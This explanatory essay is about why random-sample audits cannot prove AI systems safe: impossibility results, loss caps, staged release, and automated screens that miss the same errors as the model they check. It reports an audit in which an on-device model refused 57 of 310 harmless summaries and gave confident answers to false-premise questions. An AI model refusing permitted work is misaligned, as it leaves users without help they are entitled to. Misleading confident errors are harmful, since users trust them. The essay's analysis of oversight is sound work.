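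Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists its three conditions on the family of distributions the auditor allows for. Every distribution in the family has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some distribution in the family, and any mixture of two distributions in the family also belongs to it.

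*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that, under these conditions, no method can guarantee its stated confidence for every distribution in the family and still give a finite interval for the mean. Because losses can't be negative, a slightly different version of the theorem applies to them, and it rules out a useful upper limit. Chen's setting includes randomised designs and designs whose stopping point depends on the results so far, so a cleverer sampling plan doesn't avoid the problem.

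The impossibility result depends mainly on the condition about mixtures. System B is System A mixed with a tiny chance of disaster. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) points out that a sample of size *n* can't reveal a contamination much rarer than 1/*n*. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves the impossibility with a similar construction, in which losses are usually zero but occasionally as large as the proof requires.

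Real losses are always finite, but that doesn't give a useful limit on the average loss. If no output could cost more than $100 trillion, roughly the value of everything the world produces in a year, 3,000 clean reviews would only bound the average loss at $100 billion per output.

A much smaller cap does help. If software blocks every refund above $1,000, the same 3,000 reviews support an upper bound of 0.1% of $1,000, or $1 per output, on the average loss from wrong refunds. The cap must come from a rule that the system can't break. The largest loss in the sample can't serve as the cap, because System B's sample usually contains no losses.

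*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists other assumptions that make limits possible, including a known limit on the variance or on how quickly large values become rare. For instance, the average loss can't exceed

$$\sqrt{E[Y^2]\times P(Y>0)}$$

where *Y* is the loss from one output. If the auditor knows that the root-mean-square loss is at most $100, and the sample shows that at most 0.1% of outputs cause any loss, the average is at most $3.16. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) stresses that someone must know such a limit in advance. System B's root-mean-square loss is $1 million, and a clean sample would suggest that it is zero.

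Developers can also cap total losses. If an agent can refund at most $50,000 a day, it can't lose more than that a day on refunds, even if all of them are wrong. This limit holds without any sampling. But spending limits don't cap the harm from a leaked password or bad medical advice.

The British nuclear industry has used a related approach, limiting how much a safety argument may rely on software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, its guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed greater protection, its designers had to add separate safety systems.

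### Outputs that nobody can list

Every sampling design needs a list of outputs, or at least a point through which all of them pass. When a language model runs on people's own phones and laptops, its developer may have neither. Outputs that nobody collects have no chance of being selected, however many there are.

Researchers can still test a copy of the model. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the on-device language model, with roughly 3 billion parameters, that Apple makes available to app developers. They asked it 110 questions based on false premises, such as ones about things that don't exist, and it gave a confident answer to 69% of them. It also refused to summarise 57 of 310 harmless texts.

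These results show real defects, but not how often users encounter them. If one question in ten had a false premise, the model would give confident false answers to about 7% of all questions. If one in 10,000 did, the figure would be 0.007%. Nobody can tell which estimate is closer without data on what people ask.

User complaints are unlikely to fill the gap left by sampling, because people don't report wrong answers that they can't recognize as wrong. Pandey and colleagues compared 858 correct and 2,161 wrong answers, all given with high confidence, on 15 features that a user could see, such as length and hedging. A classifier using these features scored 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

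The developer could invite a random sample of device owners to share their outputs for a week. This would restore known inclusion probabilities for everyone who agreed. But the audit would still miss the outputs of those who refused, who might use the model differently, perhaps for more private questions.

### Harm that occurs before the review

An audit can reveal that an agent deleted a customer's database, but it can't undo the deletion. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions on its API were irreversible. At that rate, a service with 10 million actions a day would take 80,000 irreversible ones. If one in 1,000 of those is a serious mistake, an auditor who reviews a random 3,000 of them the next morning has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, but by then mistakes have already affected about 80 customers.

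Reviewing actions before they happen can prevent harm, but only from the actions reviewed. Checking a random 3,000 of the 80,000 in advance would prevent about 4% of the damage. Checking all of them at two minutes each would take 2,700 hours a day, or about 330 people working eight-hour shifts. A large business may be able to afford this, especially if it keeps backups or delays deletion for a week so that fewer actions need approval.

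Staged release also limits harm, though not in the way people might expect. Suppose a developer has seen 3,000 clean outputs, knows nothing else about the system, and expands its use in stages to *n*₁, *n*₂ and eventually *n*ₖ outputs in total. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance of completing every stage without a failure is

$$\frac{3{,}000}{n_1}\times\frac{n_1}{n_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{n_{k-1}}{n_k}=\frac{3{,}000}{n_k}$$

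The chance of reaching 10 million outputs without a failure is 0.03% whether the developer gets there in one step or in 100, because the terms for the intermediate stages cancel.

Releasing a system in stages puts fewer outputs at risk when a failure occurs. If staff need a day to notice a problem and switch the system off, users might receive 10,000 more outputs during an early stage, compared with 10 million after a full release. Early stages also create logs of new uses, so the auditor can start sampling them. Staging works well for faults that do a little harm many times, but if the first failure is catastrophic, staging only delays it.

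### Screening every output

Automated screening avoids some of these problems because it can check every output before anyone uses it, including outputs on a device with no central log. It can also block a harmful action before it happens, which a later audit cannot do. Even so, a service with good screening still needs sampling.

Screening lowers the failure rate among the outputs it lets through, but it doesn't reduce the number of reviews needed to show that the rate is below a given level. Suppose one output in 100,000 is a failure and the screen catches 99% of failures. About one in 10 million released outputs is then a failure, but showing that the rate is this low requires reviewing about 30 million released outputs and finding no failures.

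The auditor might hope to save work by measuring the two stages separately. About 300,000 clean reviews of unscreened outputs would show that at most one in 100,000 fails. If the screen then caught 300 out of 300 known failures, at most 1% would get past it. Multiplying the limits gives one in 10 million for about 1% of the work. (Each limit has its own 5% chance of error, so the confidence in the product is closer to 90%.)

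It is hard to find 300 failures that represent the real ones. If failures occur once in 100,000 outputs, finding 300 by random sampling takes about 30 million reviews, which is the workload the auditor was trying to avoid. Failures that the screen flagged are easier to find, but they exclude the ones it misses. Developers therefore usually write examples or provoke failures deliberately, and must assume that the screen catches real failures as often as it catches these.

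That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose 90% of real failures are obvious and the screen misses only 0.1% of them, while the other 10% are subtle and it misses half. Overall, it misses about 5% of failures. If the developer's examples are all obvious failures, the developer will estimate a miss rate of 0.1%, about 50 times too low.

Engineers had the same problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions run once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as 1%.

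In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, Littlewood and Strigini suggest, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. A model and its screen may well fail on the same inputs for this reason, especially if the screen is a similar model with similar training.

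In their audit, Pandey and colleagues screened the on-device model's answers by asking each question several times and withholding the answer if the attempts disagreed. Confident answers to false-premise questions fell from 75% to 3%, and the share of correct answers among those let through rose from 43% to 83%. This is a large improvement for a method that needs no access to the model's internals, but 17% of the answers let through were still wrong. The method can't catch an error that the model makes consistently, and users who know that the answers have passed a check may trust those errors more.

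### When a tolerable average is enough

Many uses of AI don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in 10 million. Suppose employees who approve refunds make mistakes in 2% of cases. An AI agent takes over, and reviewers find 15 mistakes in a random sample of 3,000 of its decisions, which gives an estimated error rate of 0.5% with a 95% upper limit of about 0.8%. If its mistakes are no more harmful than the employees' were, customers are better off with the agent, and requiring near-perfection would keep the worse system in place.

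Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about robotic surgery. Human surgeons make mistakes, so a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the current risk. In their 2011 article, they add that regulators could set less demanding requirements for some systems, at least at first. People would then have to decide openly how much risk society should accept, instead of claiming more than the technical evidence can prove.

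Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, defends modest measurements from a defence engineer's point of view. In Britain, safety arguments often have to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable". Ashmore argues that measuring reliability is important for showing this and is feasible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Engineers who only follow a standard when they could have measured reliability may miss chances to reduce risk.

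Some engineers hold that nobody can put useful probabilities on design faults, so regulators should require good development practices instead. The aviation software standard DO-178B similarly set no numerical target for software errors. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini reply to the engineers that deciding which practices give better assurance is itself a question about probabilities.

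The case for accepting a tolerable average error rate is convincing when each mistake does limited harm and somebody can correct it. It also depends on who the mistakes affect. An error rate of 0.5% may be acceptable if the errors are spread over all customers, but not if one small group receives nearly all of them, as in the payroll example.

It is harder to agree on which uses belong in this category, since a system's permissions can change between audits. A coding assistant that only suggests edits may qualify easily, because a programmer can reject a bad one. If the same assistant is given the password to a live database, a single mistake could destroy years of records. Its average error rate on suggested edits would then be a poor basis for deciding whether to let it run unsupervised.
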